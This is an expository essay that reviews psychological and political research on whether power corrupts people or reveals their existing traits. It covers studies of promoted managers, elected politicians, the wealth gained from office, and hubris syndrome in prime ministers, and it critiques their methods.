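Power can also bring out behavior that doesn't come from a lasting trait. Nathanael Fast and Serena Chen (2009) argued that powerful people become aggressive when they feel incompetent, because authority makes people feel they ought to be good at the job. The Association for Psychological Science's *A Simple 'Thanks' Can Tame the Barking Boss* reports that Fast found this pattern in both laboratory and field experiments, and that aggression fell when something raised the person's sense of self-worth.

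If a boost to self-worth is enough to make a boss less harsh, the harshness was probably not a fixed trait. An organisation might then do more good by training new managers than by screening them for dark traits. This explanation does not cover bosses who are both cruel and confident.

The fear of losing power can have a similar effect, but only on some people. In an experiment by Maner and Mead (2010), students led a group after learning that they could lose the position if they performed badly. Unlike leaders who wanted to be looked up to, those who liked to give orders tended to exclude talented members, protecting their own position at the group's expense. Approach-inhibition theory instead implies that insecurity makes leaders more careful. Both effects could be real if insecure leaders are more careful in general but ruthless toward possible rivals.

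In another experiment, Williams, Gruenfeld and Guillory (2017) gave power to men who differed in how they felt about the influence they already had. Nautilus reports that men who felt entitled to more power became more hostile towards women when they were given it, while men who were comfortable with what they had became less hostile.

### Power without respect

Galinsky's claim that power is more dangerous without status comes from an experiment by Fast, Halevy and Galinsky (2012). According to the Kellogg School of Management, students expected to work with a fellow student on a business exercise. The researchers randomly gave them the respected role of "idea producer" or the lowly role of "worker", and varied how much power went with it. Each student then picked activities for their partner from a list of ten, some of them demeaning, such as barking like a dog. Students who had power but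 a lowly role picked more demeaning activities.

*When the Bases of Social Hierarchy Collide*, by Anicich, Fast and colleagues, reports five follow-up studies, some of them on real working relationships. People with power but little status were involved in more conflict and treated others in more demeaning ways. The researchers describe a vicious circle in which a disrespected official treats people badly, they respect the official even less, and the official grows more resentful. Studies of real workplaces can't settle whether the disrespect or the bad treatment came first, because people may have withdrawn their respect from someone who was already rude. The student experiment avoids this problem by assigning roles at random.

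Halevy told the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2016) that people with power but low standing cause trouble because of their unenviable position, not because they are unpleasant. This counts against the view that power only exposes true character. If power frees people to act on their feelings, and a humiliating job makes almost anyone resentful, then an ordinary person in that job may become a petty tyrant without having any dark trait. The equation still applies, but *D* now describes the person's mood and circumstances. As a remedy, Halevy and his colleagues advise organisations not to create jobs that combine low standing with a lot of power over others.

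### Flattery and filtered news

Tobore argues that subordinates' praise and grovelling feed a powerful person's false sense of superiority, and that few people dare to challenge someone who can punish them. Over time, the leader loses touch with reality, takes harmless jokes as insults, and treats anyone who disagrees as a threat. Tobore does not test this explanation.

Fear could keep a leader from hearing any criticism of a bad plan. Suppose a leader proposes one to ten advisers. Three like it and say so, and seven think it is a mistake. If each critic independently has a 50% chance of speaking up, the leader has less than a 1% chance of hearing no criticism. If fear cuts each critic's chance of speaking up to 10%, the leader hears only praise 48% of the time. Even a modest, fair-minded leader who takes these reactions at face value will become overconfident after a few years.

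Flattery can therefore lead to bad conduct even in a leader without a bad disposition. Disposition still matters, because leaders affect how much their staff tell them. A leader who shouts at the first critic will hear from fewer critics next time, while one who understands the problem will treat silence as almost no evidence of agreement and ask for objections. So a small initial difference in temperament could grow into a large difference in what two leaders believe.

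Praise may make an insecure manager less aggressive in the short term, but it may also leave the manager less well informed later. Sincerely thanking the manager for something they did well should do less damage than flattery, because it doesn't hide mistakes.

### When a disposition would never have shown itself

Suppose a man lives blamelessly as a village schoolteacher, then seizes a country and has his critics shot. According to the amplification account, he was always disposed to do this, whereas according to the corruption account, power made him a murderer. On either account, he would have died with a good reputation if he had stayed in the village, so it's unclear whether the two disagree about anything.

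They disagree about other people. A glass is fragile before anyone drops it, and the word is useful because some glasses would survive the same fall. If most schoolteachers would have given up power or used it decently, then something about this man explains the killings. If nearly every schoolteacher would have done as he did, his character explains very little. In the equation, a disposition that everyone shares means that *D* is always 1, so

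*H* = (*b*₀ + *b*₂) + (*b*₁ + *b*₃)*P*

and no data could separate *b*₁ from *b*₃. Amplification and corruption then make the same predictions about conduct. Yudkowsky's conjecture about sincere revolutionaries is of this kind, because he thinks almost everyone inherited the tendency.

Amplification makes a distinct prediction only if a measurement taken before people gain power can identify who will get worse. The measurement can be of something other than bad behaviour. In the experiment by Mead and colleagues, participants with high testosterone who did not become boss were no more entitled than the others, so a questionnaire about entitlement would not have identified them, but a saliva sample might have. If no test could have identified the schoolteacher, saying that he was a tyrant all along only describes what happened.

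The practical difference is between choosing people carefully and limiting what anyone can do. Melissa Williams, a psychologist who studies how power corrupts, told Nautilus that voters should look at what candidates did before running for office and whether it benefited themselves or a wider public. This is sensible advice if past conduct reveals character, but it works less well for dispositions that appear only with great power. An employer could try people out in small posts first, but an official who would take only bribes of $50,000 or more would pass every test with a smaller one.

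## Personality change after promotion into management

Researchers have followed people through ordinary promotions to find out whether power changes a lasting trait. *Openness to Experience as a Predictor and Outcome of Upward Job Changes* describes promoting people at random as very difficult and unethical. Selection therefore remains a possible explanation for every result of this kind.

### How a job could change a trait

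Suppose a nurse becomes a ward manager. She has to plan the rota, chase late paperwork and answer for other people's mistakes. Senior staff praise her when she is organised and complain when she forgets something. After a few years, planning ahead has become a habit that she keeps up at home too, which means her personality has changed as well as her behaviour at work.

*Can Becoming a Leader Change Your Personality?* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2020) explains change using a theory that personality changes most when a new role puts strong pressure on people to act and makes clear how they should act. Some psychologists still defend an older view that adult traits develop from within as the body matures and hardly respond to circumstances.

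Wille and colleagues describe how a job could raise narcissism by changing how people see themselves. A sales manager who keeps beating the targets may conclude that he sells better than his colleagues. He enjoys being praised, so he starts to seek admiration. He also looks back on his promotions and treats them as evidence of his worth. In time, "I'm better than the others at work" may become "I'm better than other people". This last step may happen only in people who see their work as central to who they are.

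A management job could therefore make someone more reliable, more arrogant, or both. It could also reduce narcissism, because adult roles usually require people to get on with others for years, which is hard for someone who has contempt for their interests. The effect should depend on what the job demands and rewards. Managers at a firm that promotes people for humiliating their rivals would learn different habits from managers on a hospital ward.

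A job may strengthen the same traits that helped people get it. If slightly narcissistic people win promotion, and promotion makes them more narcissistic, they will have a better chance of the next promotion. Wille and colleagues set out to test whether selection and corruption reinforce each other in this way.

### Belgian graduates over 22 years

Three months before they graduated, 934 Belgian students took a personality questionnaire in 1994. Wille and colleagues used these answers and others from 2009 and 2016, when the participants were about 37 and 44. None of the students had a management post in 1994, so rank could not have affected their first scores.

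The questionnaire has 240 statements that measure 30 narrow traits, or facets. It has no narcissism scale, so the researchers combined the 13 facets that experts consider typical of a narcissistic personality. Six are the facets of agreeableness, scored in reverse: modesty, altruism, sympathy, straightforwardness, trust and willingness to give way. The other seven are high anger, assertiveness, thrill-seeking and appetite for novelty, and low warmth, embarrassment and emotional openness.

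This score is closer to the core of dark traits than a measure of admiration-seeking would be, because it includes manipulativeness, exploitation and lack of empathy. But we can't tell from a total which facets changed. The score is in effect an average of the 13 facets, with a standard deviation of 0.25. If a manager became one point more assertive and no other facet changed, their narcissism score would rise by 0.08 points, or about 0.3 standard deviations, even though they were no less kind or honest.

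Participants also reported their job level on a five-level scale, from below management to top management in a company with more than 250 employees. The average level was 1.07 in 2009 and 1.28 in 2016. These averages make sense only if the lowest level was scored as 0, so the typical participant was in lower management.

Many people dropped out of the study, which had narcissism scores for 933 people in 1994, 366 in 2009 and 293 in 2016. Those who left before 2009 had not differed reliably in narcissism from those who stayed (*p* = 0.099), and those who left after 2009 had not differed reliably in narcissism or rank. The researchers also tested whether dropping out depended on anything they had measured and found no sign that it did. These checks cannot rule out that people stopped answering because of how they had changed since they were last measured. If promotion made some managers more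 self-important and therefore less willing to fill in questionnaires, the study would miss them.

### Which came first, narcissism or rank?

Wille and colleagues analysed the scores with a latent difference model. It separates each score into a true value and measurement error, then estimates what predicts the change in the true value from one test to the next. In simplified form, the change in a person's narcissism from 2009 to 2016 is

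Δ*N* = *s* + β*N*₂₀₀₉ + φ(*N*₂₀₀₉ − *N*₁₉₉₄) + ζ*R*₂₀₀₉

where *N* is narcissism, *R* is rank and *s* is the person's own steady trend. The estimates were −0.04 for β, −0.76 for φ and −0.04 for ζ, and *s* averaged 0.09. With the average scores filled in, this gives

0.09 − 0.04 × 2.69 − 0.76 × (−0.01) − 0.04 × 1.07 ≈ −0.05

which matches the small fall in average narcissism over those years, from 2.69 to 2.64. Individual trends differed widely, so some people became more narcissistic while others became less so.

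A second set of equations covers changes in rank. These are the estimates that link the two, with 95% credible intervals, which have a 95% probability of containing the true value if the model is right:

| Relationship | Estimate | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between a person's trends in narcissism and in rank | 0.35 | 0.19 to 0.50 |
| Correlation between narcissism as a student and later trend in rank | 0.17 | 0.05 to 0.29 |
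| Effect of narcissism on the next change in rank | 0.03 | 0.01 to 0.09 |
| Effect of change in narcissism on the next change in rank | −0.58 | −0.94 to 0.11 |
| Effect of rank in 2009 on the next change in narcissism | −0.04 | −0.06 to −0.02 |

Narcissism and rank rose together, as the researchers had expected, but a correlation between two trends doesn't show which came first. Narcissism did predict later promotion. A student who scored one standard deviation higher in 1994 was about a fifth of a rung higher in 2016. Most of this difference comes from the correlation of 0.17. The separate effect of 0.03 would add less than a hundredth of a rung for each standard deviation of narcissism.

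Narcissism grew less over the next seven years in people who had risen further by 2009. Wille and colleagues had predicted the opposite. They suggest that narcissism helps people win new posts but becomes a handicap once they have held a post for a long time, so the pressure to become more narcissistic eases. They conclude that the order of events supports selection more than corruption.

But the −0.04 compares people who have the same steady trend in narcissism, so it does not mean that managers became humbler than everyone else. Those who rose further tended to have steeper upward trends. The published correlations allow a simpler comparison, between people who were middle managers in 2009 and people who were still below management. The future middle managers were already about 0.25 standard deviations more narcissistic in 1994, and the gap was about 0.5 in both 2009 and 2016.

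About half of the gap therefore existed before anyone had a job. That half must be selection, unless something earlier in the students' lives made them both more narcissistic and more likely to become managers. The other half appeared over the next 15 years and could be an effect of management. If management caused all of it, and scores follow a bell curve, becoming a middle manager would raise a person's chance of being in the most narcissistic 5% of the population from 5% to about 8%.

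Selection could also explain the second half. People's narcissism changes for many reasons, and employers promote people based on how they seem at 32, not how they were as students ten years earlier. If employers favour the most self-assured candidates, the gap between managers' scores and other people's will be wider around the time of promotion than it was at university, even if management changes nobody. The study included no tests between 1994 and 2009, so it can't show whether selection or the experience of managing widened the gap.

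The corruption account predicts that people get worse the longer they hold power, but the gap did not grow from 2009 to 2016. This is modest evidence against steady corruption in ordinary management jobs. The first promotion may still have had a quick effect that then levelled off.

### New supervisors in the United States and Australia

Li and colleagues compared people who became supervisors with similar people who did not. They used two national surveys that each tested people three times, about ten years apart in the United States and four years apart in Australia. The new supervisors supervised nobody at the first test but supervised others at the second and third.

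To find a fair comparison group, the researchers estimated each person's probability of becoming a supervisor from their age, gender, education, income and Big Five scores at the first test. They matched each new supervisor with up to two people who had a similar probability but never became supervisors. This left 90 new supervisors and 161 comparison people in the United States, and 431 new supervisors and 818 comparison people in Australia.

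The new supervisors became more conscientious than their matched comparison groups, with an effect size of 0.37 in the United States and 0.12 in Australia. If scores follow a bell curve, about 64% of the American supervisors and 55% of the Australian ones ended up above their comparison group's average. For groups of this size, the 95% confidence intervals are roughly 0.11 to 0.63 for the United States and 0 to 0.24 for Australia, so the true effect may well be small in both countries.

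In Australia, the supervisors also reported a larger increase in job demands, such as having to work fast. Once Li and colleagues took this increase into account, becoming a supervisor was no longer separately linked to conscientiousness. This fits the idea that job demands change personality. But participants rated both their own personality and workload, and someone who has become more conscientious may take on more work or notice more that needs doing.

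A conscientious manager can still be callous, so agreeableness is more relevant here. Both surveys asked people how sympathetic they were, along with similar questions about being caring or kind, and Li and colleagues found that promotion had no significant effect on the answers in either country. The Australian sample was large enough to detect an effect of about 0.12. Becoming a supervisor therefore seems unlikely to make people much less kind, at least by their own account.

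However, the researchers counted only people who still supervised others at the third test. This left out anyone who was promoted, became a bully and lost the post within a few years, and anyone who disliked having authority and gave it up. The study therefore describes people the job suited, which probably makes promotion look better for character than it is.

### Changes that begin before promotion

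*Longitudinal Bidirectional Associations between Personality and Becoming a Leader* (Asselmann, Holst and Specht, 2022) found that people start to change before they become leaders. The study used an annual national survey in Germany to compare 2,683 people who became leaders with 33,663 who did not. Years before their promotion, the future leaders were more extraverted, open, emotionally stable, conscientious and willing to take risks. They also trusted other people more. Distrust is one of the 13 facets in the Belgian narcissism score, so in this respect the future leaders looked less dark than other people.

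As promotion approached, future leaders, particularly men, became even more extraverted, open and willing to take risks, and felt more in control of their lives. After promotion, they became less extraverted, less willing to take risks and less conscientious, while their self-esteem rose. The traits that had risen before promotion returned to their original levels, according to *Zur Führung wird man nicht geboren*, a summary from the Berlin science park Adlershof.

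This pattern can mislead anyone who tests people only once before promotion and once after. Suppose extraversion rises by 0.2 standard deviations in the five years before promotion and falls back in the five years after it. The apparent effect of promotion then depends entirely on when the researchers test people:

| First test | Second test | Apparent effect of promotion |
|---|---|---|
| Five years before | At promotion | +0.2 |
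| At promotion | Five years after | −0.2 |
| Five years before | Five years after | 0 |

Matching promoted and unpromoted employees on personality scores doesn't isolate the effect of promotion, because two people with the same score may already be changing at different rates. Elections offer a better comparison, since candidates who narrowly lose have prepared just as the winners have and the result is nearly random. Companies rarely decide promotions this way.

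Li and colleagues checked whether something similar could explain their result. Among people who did not yet supervise anyone at the second test, those who had become more conscientious since the first were no more likely to be supervisors by the third. This fits the German results, in which conscientiousness was not among the traits that rose as promotion approached. After promotion, however, conscientiousness rose in the American and Australian supervisors, compared with their matches, but fell in the German leaders. This may be partly because Li and colleagues kept only people who stayed in the role, but the difference makes even the best-supported effect of promotion uncertain.

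Personality may change before promotion because some people deliberately prepare for the role. Others may already be doing part of the job, for example by standing in for an absent manager, in which case power came before the title and could have caused the change. Or people's confidence may go up and down, and employers promote them when it is up. Their scores would then fall back to normal later even if neither preparation nor power had any effect. Asselmann gives an explanation close to this last one in Adlershof's *First risk-prone, then self-confident*. She says that outgoing people who take risks are good at selling themselves, so they are more likely to want an executive post and to get one.

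Only a change caused by early, informal power would support the corruption account. Asselmann and colleagues also report no clear rise in a dark trait. The closest change is higher self-esteem, but people can think well of themselves without thinking they are better than others or deserve special treatment.

### Narcissism usually falls with age

In *You're Still so Vain*, Wetzel, Grijalva and colleagues (2020) tested 486 students in their first week at the University of California, Berkeley, and retested 237 of them 23 years later, at about age 41. Narcissism had fallen (*d* = 0.79), so the average 41-year-old scored lower than about 79% of the group had at 18. Entitlement (*d* = 0.82), the wish to lead (*d* = 0.67) and vanity (*d* = 0.46) also fell.

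Wetzel and colleagues found that the leadership part of narcissism fell less in people who supervised others. They did not find this difference in entitlement, which does more harm to other people. In a University of Illinois press release, Grijalva described the result more broadly, as a smaller decline in narcissism among supervisors, and said that supervisory roles helped to maintain it. The job itself may explain the difference in leadership scores, since one statement that raises the score is "People always seem to recognize my authority", which a supervisor can truthfully choose.

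The order of events is also unclear. The researchers measured narcissism only twice and recorded people's jobs at the second test. Some people may have kept their taste for authority for some other reason and later become supervisors. Narcissism at 18 did predict who would be a supervisor at 41, which is better evidence for selection because the students took the first test before their careers began.

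Only 3% of participants became more narcissistic overall, according to the press release. Wetzel and colleagues counted a person as having changed only if the difference was too large to be explained by measurement error, so a manager who became slightly more arrogant would have counted as unchanged. Still, large increases were rare in a group where most people had good careers and nearly a third had a doctorate or a degree in medicine or law.

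Average narcissism hardly changed among the Belgian graduates, even though the two studies cover similar periods of life. The Belgians were about four years older at the first test, and the two questionnaires measure narcissism differently. Wetzel and colleagues also cite a study of more than 7,500 young Germans whose admiration-seeking did not change between the ages of 19 and 29. It is therefore still unclear how narcissism typically develops in adulthood, and researchers need to know this before they can say how far managers differ from the typical pattern.

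### What the work involves

People of the same rank can do very different work. One middle manager may spend the week training new staff while another negotiates contracts. Heyde, Wille and colleagues (2024), in *Reciprocal Relationships Between Narcissism and Agentic Versus Communal Work Activities*, studied the work itself. They tested 1,513 graduates four times over six years, starting before they entered their first jobs. They distinguished agentic work (asserting oneself and getting ahead) from communal work (relating to other people, for example by helping them).

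More narcissistic students went into jobs with more agentic work. Their narcissism did not predict later changes in how much of this work they did, so selection seems to have happened mainly when they entered the jobs. Those who did more communal work became less narcissistic over time, especially if the work involved relating to and helping others.

This result supports the idea that a job can change a dark trait, though here the change was for the better. It could also help explain why studies of rank give such weak and inconsistent results. If some management posts consist largely of helping people and others largely of beating competitors, their effects on narcissism could cancel out on average. If so, an organisation worried about narcissism in its managers could make sure that senior posts keep some direct responsibility for helping individual people.

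The graduates were not randomly assigned to communal work, and people who are growing more considerate may seek it out. The study also stopped after six years, when few of them could have reached senior posts, so it shows how work affects young employees, most of whom had little power over anyone.

### Admiration and rivalry

A single narcissism score combines admiration, the desire to stand out, with rivalry, hostility towards anyone who might outshine you. In *Longitudinal Associations of Narcissism with Interpersonal, Intrapersonal, and Institutional Outcomes*, Leckelt, Richter and colleagues measured the two separately in 1,526 German adults in 2013 and 2015. People high in admiration agree with statements such as "Being a very special person gives me a lot of strength", while those high in rivalry agree with ones such as "I want my rivals to fail".

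Among people with the same leadership status and level of rivalry in 2013, those who scored higher on admiration were more likely to hold a leadership post two years later (β = 0.13, *p* = 0.024). Rivalry did not predict holding a leadership post (β = −0.06, *p* = 0.32). More hostile people were more likely to be registered as unemployed in 2015 (β = 0.18).

Admiration-seekers also tend to be hostile, since admiration and rivalry scores had a correlation of 0.52. When Leckelt and colleagues did not hold rivalry constant, admiration-seekers' advantage fell by about half, to 0.06. Employers who promote people for their self-assurance will therefore get some hostile managers too, even though hostility doesn't help anyone's career.

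In the Belgian study, narcissism predicted promotion. The study's narcissism score gives a lot of weight to antagonism, but the more assertive participants may have been the ones promoted. Wille and colleagues acknowledge that they treated narcissism as a single trait and that its parts may develop differently.

Wetzel, Lüdtke and colleagues (2026), in *A multiwave study on changes in narcissism*, also found evidence of selection. They tested 3,599 adults aged 18 to 80 several times over about two years, and more narcissistic people were more likely to be promoted. Narcissism fell slightly on average, and the researchers single out romantic events, such as starting to date someone new and breaking up with a partner, as related to individual changes. Two years may be too short for a new job to change a trait, and the researchers call for larger studies with more frequent tests to confirm these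 links.

In the Belgian, Californian and German studies and this one, people who were more narcissistic, or at least more eager for admiration, were more likely to move up later. There is much weaker evidence that moving up made them more narcissistic, mainly the trends that rose together in Belgium and the smaller fall in one part of narcissism among the Californian supervisors.

### What questionnaires about oneself can miss

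Wille and colleagues, Li and colleagues, and the two teams led by Wetzel and Leckelt relied on self-ratings. This is a particular problem for testing the corruption account, because managers who have lost touch with other people's feelings may not notice that they have. Promotion can also change whom people compare themselves with. New directors who compare themselves with other directors may feel no more assertive than average, even after becoming much more so. Their self-ratings could then stay the same while their subordinates noticed a clear change.

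The bias could also run the other way, if new supervisors called themselves conscientious because they thought supervisors ought to be. Li and colleagues reply that the supervisors should then also have claimed to be calmer under stress, and they did not. This is a reasonable answer, but the researchers still recommend that future studies use ratings by other people.

Edelstein, Newton and Stewart studied women who had graduated from Radcliffe College in 1964. Observers rated the women's narcissism when they were about 43 and again when they were about 53. Wetzel and colleagues report that the 70 women became less defensive and hostile, and also less independent and ambitious, but more wilful, a category that includes self-indulgence and manipulativeness. An overall score could have hidden this increase in the part of narcissism that most resembles a dark trait. The study shows only that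 observers can detect changes for the worse in middle age, because it did not examine promotion and its participants were few and similar to one another.

Colleagues' ratings would also be hard to interpret, because promotion changes the rater's position too. Someone who used to share an office with a new manager now depends on that manager for a pay rise, and may become more sensitive to arrogance or too cautious to mention it. A spouse or an old friend from outside the firm would be a steadier judge, but would rarely see the manager at work.

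Much less is known about dark traits other than narcissism. The Belgian score includes facets that overlap with Machiavellianism and psychopathy, but the researchers did not report how each facet changed. They mention a study of young adults that tracked both narcissism and Machiavellianism and examined 30 life events, including starting a new job. It recorded these events only once, at the end, so it could not show whether an event came before or after a change in narcissism. None of the studies of promotion described here measured sadism.

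The posts were also modest. Li and colleagues counted anyone who supervised other employees, including the leader of a small team in a shop. When they used the number of people supervised, they found increases in emotional stability as well as conscientiousness, so the size of the post may matter. The average Belgian participant was in lower management after 22 years. Such managers have bosses above them, personnel departments that hear complaints, and staff who can leave. If power changes people mainly when nobody can refuse or remove them, studies of these managers would miss most of the effect.

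## Change after election and during long rule

Close elections assign power much more randomly than promotions do. Politicians also tend to have more power than the shop supervisors and middle managers in the promotion studies, and a few command a country's police and army.

### Narrow winners and losers in Zambia

*Effect of holding office on the behavior of politicians* (Enemark, Gibson and colleagues, 2016) tests whether office changes how people behave by comparing Zambian politicians who had narrowly won elections with others who had narrowly lost. Both groups played games that measure reciprocity, the habit of treating people as they have treated you. The politicians in office were more reciprocal. Because the elections could easily have gone the other way, Enemark and colleagues conclude that holding office caused the difference.

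In a common game of this kind, one player receives $10 and decides how much to send to a second player. The researcher triples that amount, and the second player decides how much to return. Someone who returns $5 whether the first player sent $3 or $9 is generous but not reciprocal. Someone who returns $2 when the first player sent $3 and $14 when they sent $9 is reciprocal, because a wary first player ends up $1 worse off and a trusting one $5 better off.

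Much of politics depends on repaying favours. A councillor backs a colleague's clinic and expects support for a new road in return. But a councillor who takes a builder's money and then gives the builder a contract is also repaying a favour. By strengthening this habit, holding office could make someone more likely to keep deals both with colleagues and with people who offer bribes.

Reciprocity seems to matter for bribery, since no court will enforce a corrupt deal and both sides therefore need some trust. Armand, Coutts and colleagues, in *Measuring corruption in the field using behavioral games*, had political leaders and citizens in northern Mozambique play a game in which citizens could offer bribes. Citizens paid bribes even though in theory nobody should, because a leader who has taken a bribe gains nothing more by keeping the bargain. The bribes went to leaders whom the researchers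 had seen taking community money, and those leaders were likely to return the favour.

Murray (2015), in *When reciprocity becomes back-scratching*, studied how well-connected people can benefit from such exchanges of favours at everyone else's expense. Suppose an official rezones a field, which earns its owner $1 million and costs 10,000 neighbours $150 each, and the owner later gives the official's son a job. The official and the owner have returned each other's favours, but the neighbours have lost $1.5 million in total, more than the owner gained.

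The Zambian result is the best evidence that political office changes its holders, but reciprocity isn't a dark trait. The comparison also can't show which group changed. The winners may have learned in office to repay favours, or the losers may have become less willing to after a narrow defeat. Politicians in office also need allies, so the winners may just have been practising a skill they need for the job.

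Politicians may also repay favours for reasons other than strategy. In *The Preference for Reciprocity in Congress*, Fong combined a survey experiment with evidence from committee assignments and from members of Congress at the end of their careers, when they have little to gain from keeping allies happy. All three suggested that legislators like repaying favours for its own sake. Fong treats this as a preference that legislators, like most people, have before they enter Congress. If so, holding office in Zambia may have strengthened an existing preference.

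No study seems to have measured politicians' dark traits, or even their general personality, both before and after they won office. The Finnish army's tests come closest, but conscripts take them only once, at about 18. If researchers retested the men who later narrowly won or lost a seat, they would have trait scores from before anyone entered politics and a nearly random assignment of power. For now, the evidence on elected politicians is mostly about their conduct.

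### New and experienced councillors in West Bengal

*Time in Office and the Changing Gender Gap in Dishonesty* (Chaudhuri, Iversen and colleagues, 2021) compared 195 newly elected village councillors in India with 205 who had already served. Each did a version of the private die-rolling task, throwing 30 times and earning more for each six they reported. If 90 people all reported honestly, their average would almost always fall between 4.6 and 5.4 sixes.

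Among the newcomers, women reported fewer sixes than men, but among the experienced councillors they reported significantly more. Experienced and inexperienced men did not differ. In the survey, however, the experienced women expressed the strongest distaste for corruption, so anyone relying on their answers would have concluded that time in office had made the women more honest.

Chaudhuri and colleagues also played games with the councillors to measure how generous, trustworthy and willing to take risks they were. Experienced women were no less generous or trustworthy than new ones, but much less afraid of risk. The pattern appeared mainly among politicians without relatives in politics. This resembles the meta-analyses in which power was linked to boldness but hardly at all to helping. Newcomers may be tempted to cheat but afraid to, and may lose that fear after five years on a council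 because they have learned that nobody checks.

That explanation depends on the experienced women having once resembled the newcomers, which the study can't confirm because it compared different people at one time. Only 44 of the experienced councillors had just won re-election. The other 161 had lost or had not stood again, and departing councillors may behave differently from new ones. Women who entered politics in an earlier election may also have been bolder from the start. The researchers cite the Zambian study as a sign that experience makes corrupt behaviour more likely, but this overstates its results, since office-holders there became better at repaying favours of any kind.

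### What office does for politicians' wealth

Economists have often used elections to measure what politicians gain from office. Wealth is easier to measure than character, and a minister whose wealth grows much faster than a salary would allow probably has another source of income.

Simply comparing winners' and losers' incomes exaggerates the gain from winning, because successful candidates are often better off to begin with. In *Politicians' Payments in a Proportional Party System*, Berg (2018) compared 539 people who entered the Swedish parliament for the first time with 1,101 who had stood for it, ranked fairly high on their party's list and never won a seat. A year before the election, the future members already had 24% more disposable income (about $32,000 compared with $26,000). Berg therefore compared how much each group's income changed, and found that winning raised disposable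 income by around 20%. If the losers' incomes had stood still, comparing incomes only after the election would have shown a gap of nearly 50%, about half of which existed before the election.

The extra money came mainly from members' official pay, and former members had no more disposable income than people who had never won. In local politics the gain was even smaller. Berg (2020), in *On the Returns to Holding Political Office*, compared Swedish candidates who barely won a seat with candidates of the same party who barely missed one, and found that winners gained no money at all. Berg's earlier paper also summarises studies from other countries:

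| Office | Estimated gain from winning |
|---|---|
| Conservative members of the British parliament | About £250,000, so that they died almost twice as wealthy as losing candidates |
| US Congress, 1850–80 | Large gains in wealth in the Civil War era |
| Prominent politicians in India | Gains in wealth, at least in the short run |
| Finnish parliament | Higher income, but the effect soon faded |
| Swedish parliament | About 20% more disposable income while in office |
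| Swedish local councils | None |

The Finnish figures may understate how long the effect lasts. Many candidates who barely lose one election win the next, and many who barely win are out of office a few years later. After two elections, both groups include politicians and non-politicians, so the difference between the groups shrinks even if those in office still gain financially from it. A study of personality that compared narrow winners and losers would have the same problem.

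Politicians' financial gains seem to depend on opportunity, whereas if office made nearly everyone greedy, politicians should get rich in most places. Members of the US Congress gained most when wartime spending soared and newspapers were focused on the war. In India, according to research cited by João Pedro Bastos, an economist who studies Brazilian mayors, state politicians gained more in states where people thought corruption was worse. The Swedish councillors may be just as fond of money as the Indian politicians but have fewer ways to get it.

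Wealth is a poor measure of character. A politician can grow rich legally, from a directorship or a book, and one who dies poor may have bullied their staff. These studies can show that holding office brings money, and sometimes that the money probably came from abuse of office, but not whether the person who took it would have refused it ten years earlier.

### Hubris syndrome

Too few people become presidents and prime ministers for researchers to learn much from their close elections, so most claims about how the highest offices change people come from individual cases. In 2009, David Owen, a former British foreign secretary who had trained as a doctor, and the psychiatrist Jonathan Davidson reviewed a century of US presidents and British prime ministers. They proposed that some leaders develop a recognisable condition in office, which they called hubris syndrome. Owen admitted that it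 was a little presumptuous to define a new syndrome forty years after giving up medicine.

The syndrome's 14 signs include referring to oneself as "we", excessive confidence in one's own judgement, recklessness, and a feeling of being answerable to God or History instead of to colleagues. Another is "hubristic incompetence", in which an overconfident leader neglects the practical details of a policy. Leaders have the syndrome if they show at least three of the signs, including at least one of the five that don't also belong to an established personality disorder. Skidelsky (2007), in *The Hubris Syndrome*, a review of Owen's earlier book on the subject, names Margaret Thatcher, Tony Blair and George W. Bush as the main examples. For Blair and Bush, Owen's evidence is the invasion of Iraq and how little thought they gave to its aftermath.

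The threshold is low for leaders whom millions of people have watched for years. Suppose a biographer has a 15% chance of seeing each sign in an ordinary prime minister, based on a careless phrase or a failed policy. If the signs are independent, that prime minister has about a 29% chance of meeting the threshold. Biographers who already think a leader is arrogant will be more likely to see each sign, which raises the chance further.

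The definition is a more serious problem. Owen told The Psychologist that the syndrome occurs only in people without mental illness whose personalities could previously have been described as normal. A leader who was grandiose at 25 therefore doesn't have it, however badly he behaves at 60. So Owen and Davidson's description of the syndrome as acquired partly repeats their definition. To find out whether power makes normal people hubristic, they would have to establish what each leader was like before taking power, using evidence from that time, and then count how many of the normal ones stayed normal.

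Owen (2010) says in *Speech by the Rt Hon Lord Owen* that the syndrome tends to fade as the leader loses power. The 2009 article's title raises the possibility that it is an "acquired personality disorder", but something that fades on leaving office looks more like a prolonged state than a lasting trait. The fading would also be hard to distinguish from a change in circumstances, because a former prime minister can no longer start wars or overrule a cabinet, and so could be as reckless as before without anyone noticing.

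Owen sees some value in hubris, which he calls essential to risk-taking in The Conversation's *Hubris, power and the correct way to topple dictators*. The Psychologist reports that he and Davidson place most of their hope for prevention in political systems, such as the two-term limit on US presidents. But Bush, who served two terms, invaded Iraq early in his third year. If a president can develop the syndrome that quickly, an eight-year limit will prevent little of the damage. Limits may also do harm. Chaudhuri and colleagues cite research in which politicians who expected a shorter career were more opportunistic in office.

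### The words of three prime ministers

Garrard, Rentoumi and colleagues (2013), in *Linguistic biomarkers of Hubris syndrome*, looked for the syndrome in transcripts, which don't depend on a biographer's memory. They compared Thatcher and Blair, who supposedly had it, with John Major, who governed between them and supposedly didn't. Four of the signs, such as saying "we" for "I", should affect a leader's choice of words. Recklessness might also make speech less predictable.

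To measure unpredictability, the researchers used Shannon entropy, which is

*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

where *p* is how often each word occurs as a share of all words, and the sum covers every word. A speaker who used only four words, equally often, would have an entropy of 2 bits. If one of the words made up 70% of the speech and the others 10% each, the figure would be about 1.4, because a listener could usually guess what was coming.

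The entropy of Thatcher's, Major's and Blair's language rose and fell, but Thatcher's and Blair's rose consistently when they were behaving hubristically. Blair also began to use "I", "me" and "sure" more. Medical Xpress' *Lady Thatcher and Tony Blair used 'hubristic language', research finds* (2013) reports that Thatcher and Blair used "we" more often relative to "I" than Major ever did.

The finding about "we" is weaker evidence of change than it seems, because the difference was present throughout the prime ministers' time in office. A habit they had from the first day did not come from governing. Two signs of hubris also conflict, because saying "I" more often over time tends to lower the ratio of "we" to "I". The phrase "we shall" became less common in the speech of both Thatcher and Blair, which is hard to explain if they acquired the royal "we" by holding power.

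A comparison of three people is weak evidence. If a marker had nothing to do with hubris, Thatcher and Blair would still both score above Major one time in three. Testing many words produces more coincidences. If researchers tested 2,000 words that had no real trend, using the usual 5% threshold, about five would change significantly over time for both Thatcher and Blair but not for Major, and two or three of those would change in the same direction for both.

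Major also governed for less time, about six and a half years compared with Thatcher's eleven and a half and Blair's ten, and had much less control over his party. If he had won three large majorities, he might have started to sound like the others. The researchers also had no independent diagnosis to compare with the transcripts. Owen, who had helped define the syndrome and decide which leaders had it, co-wrote the study.

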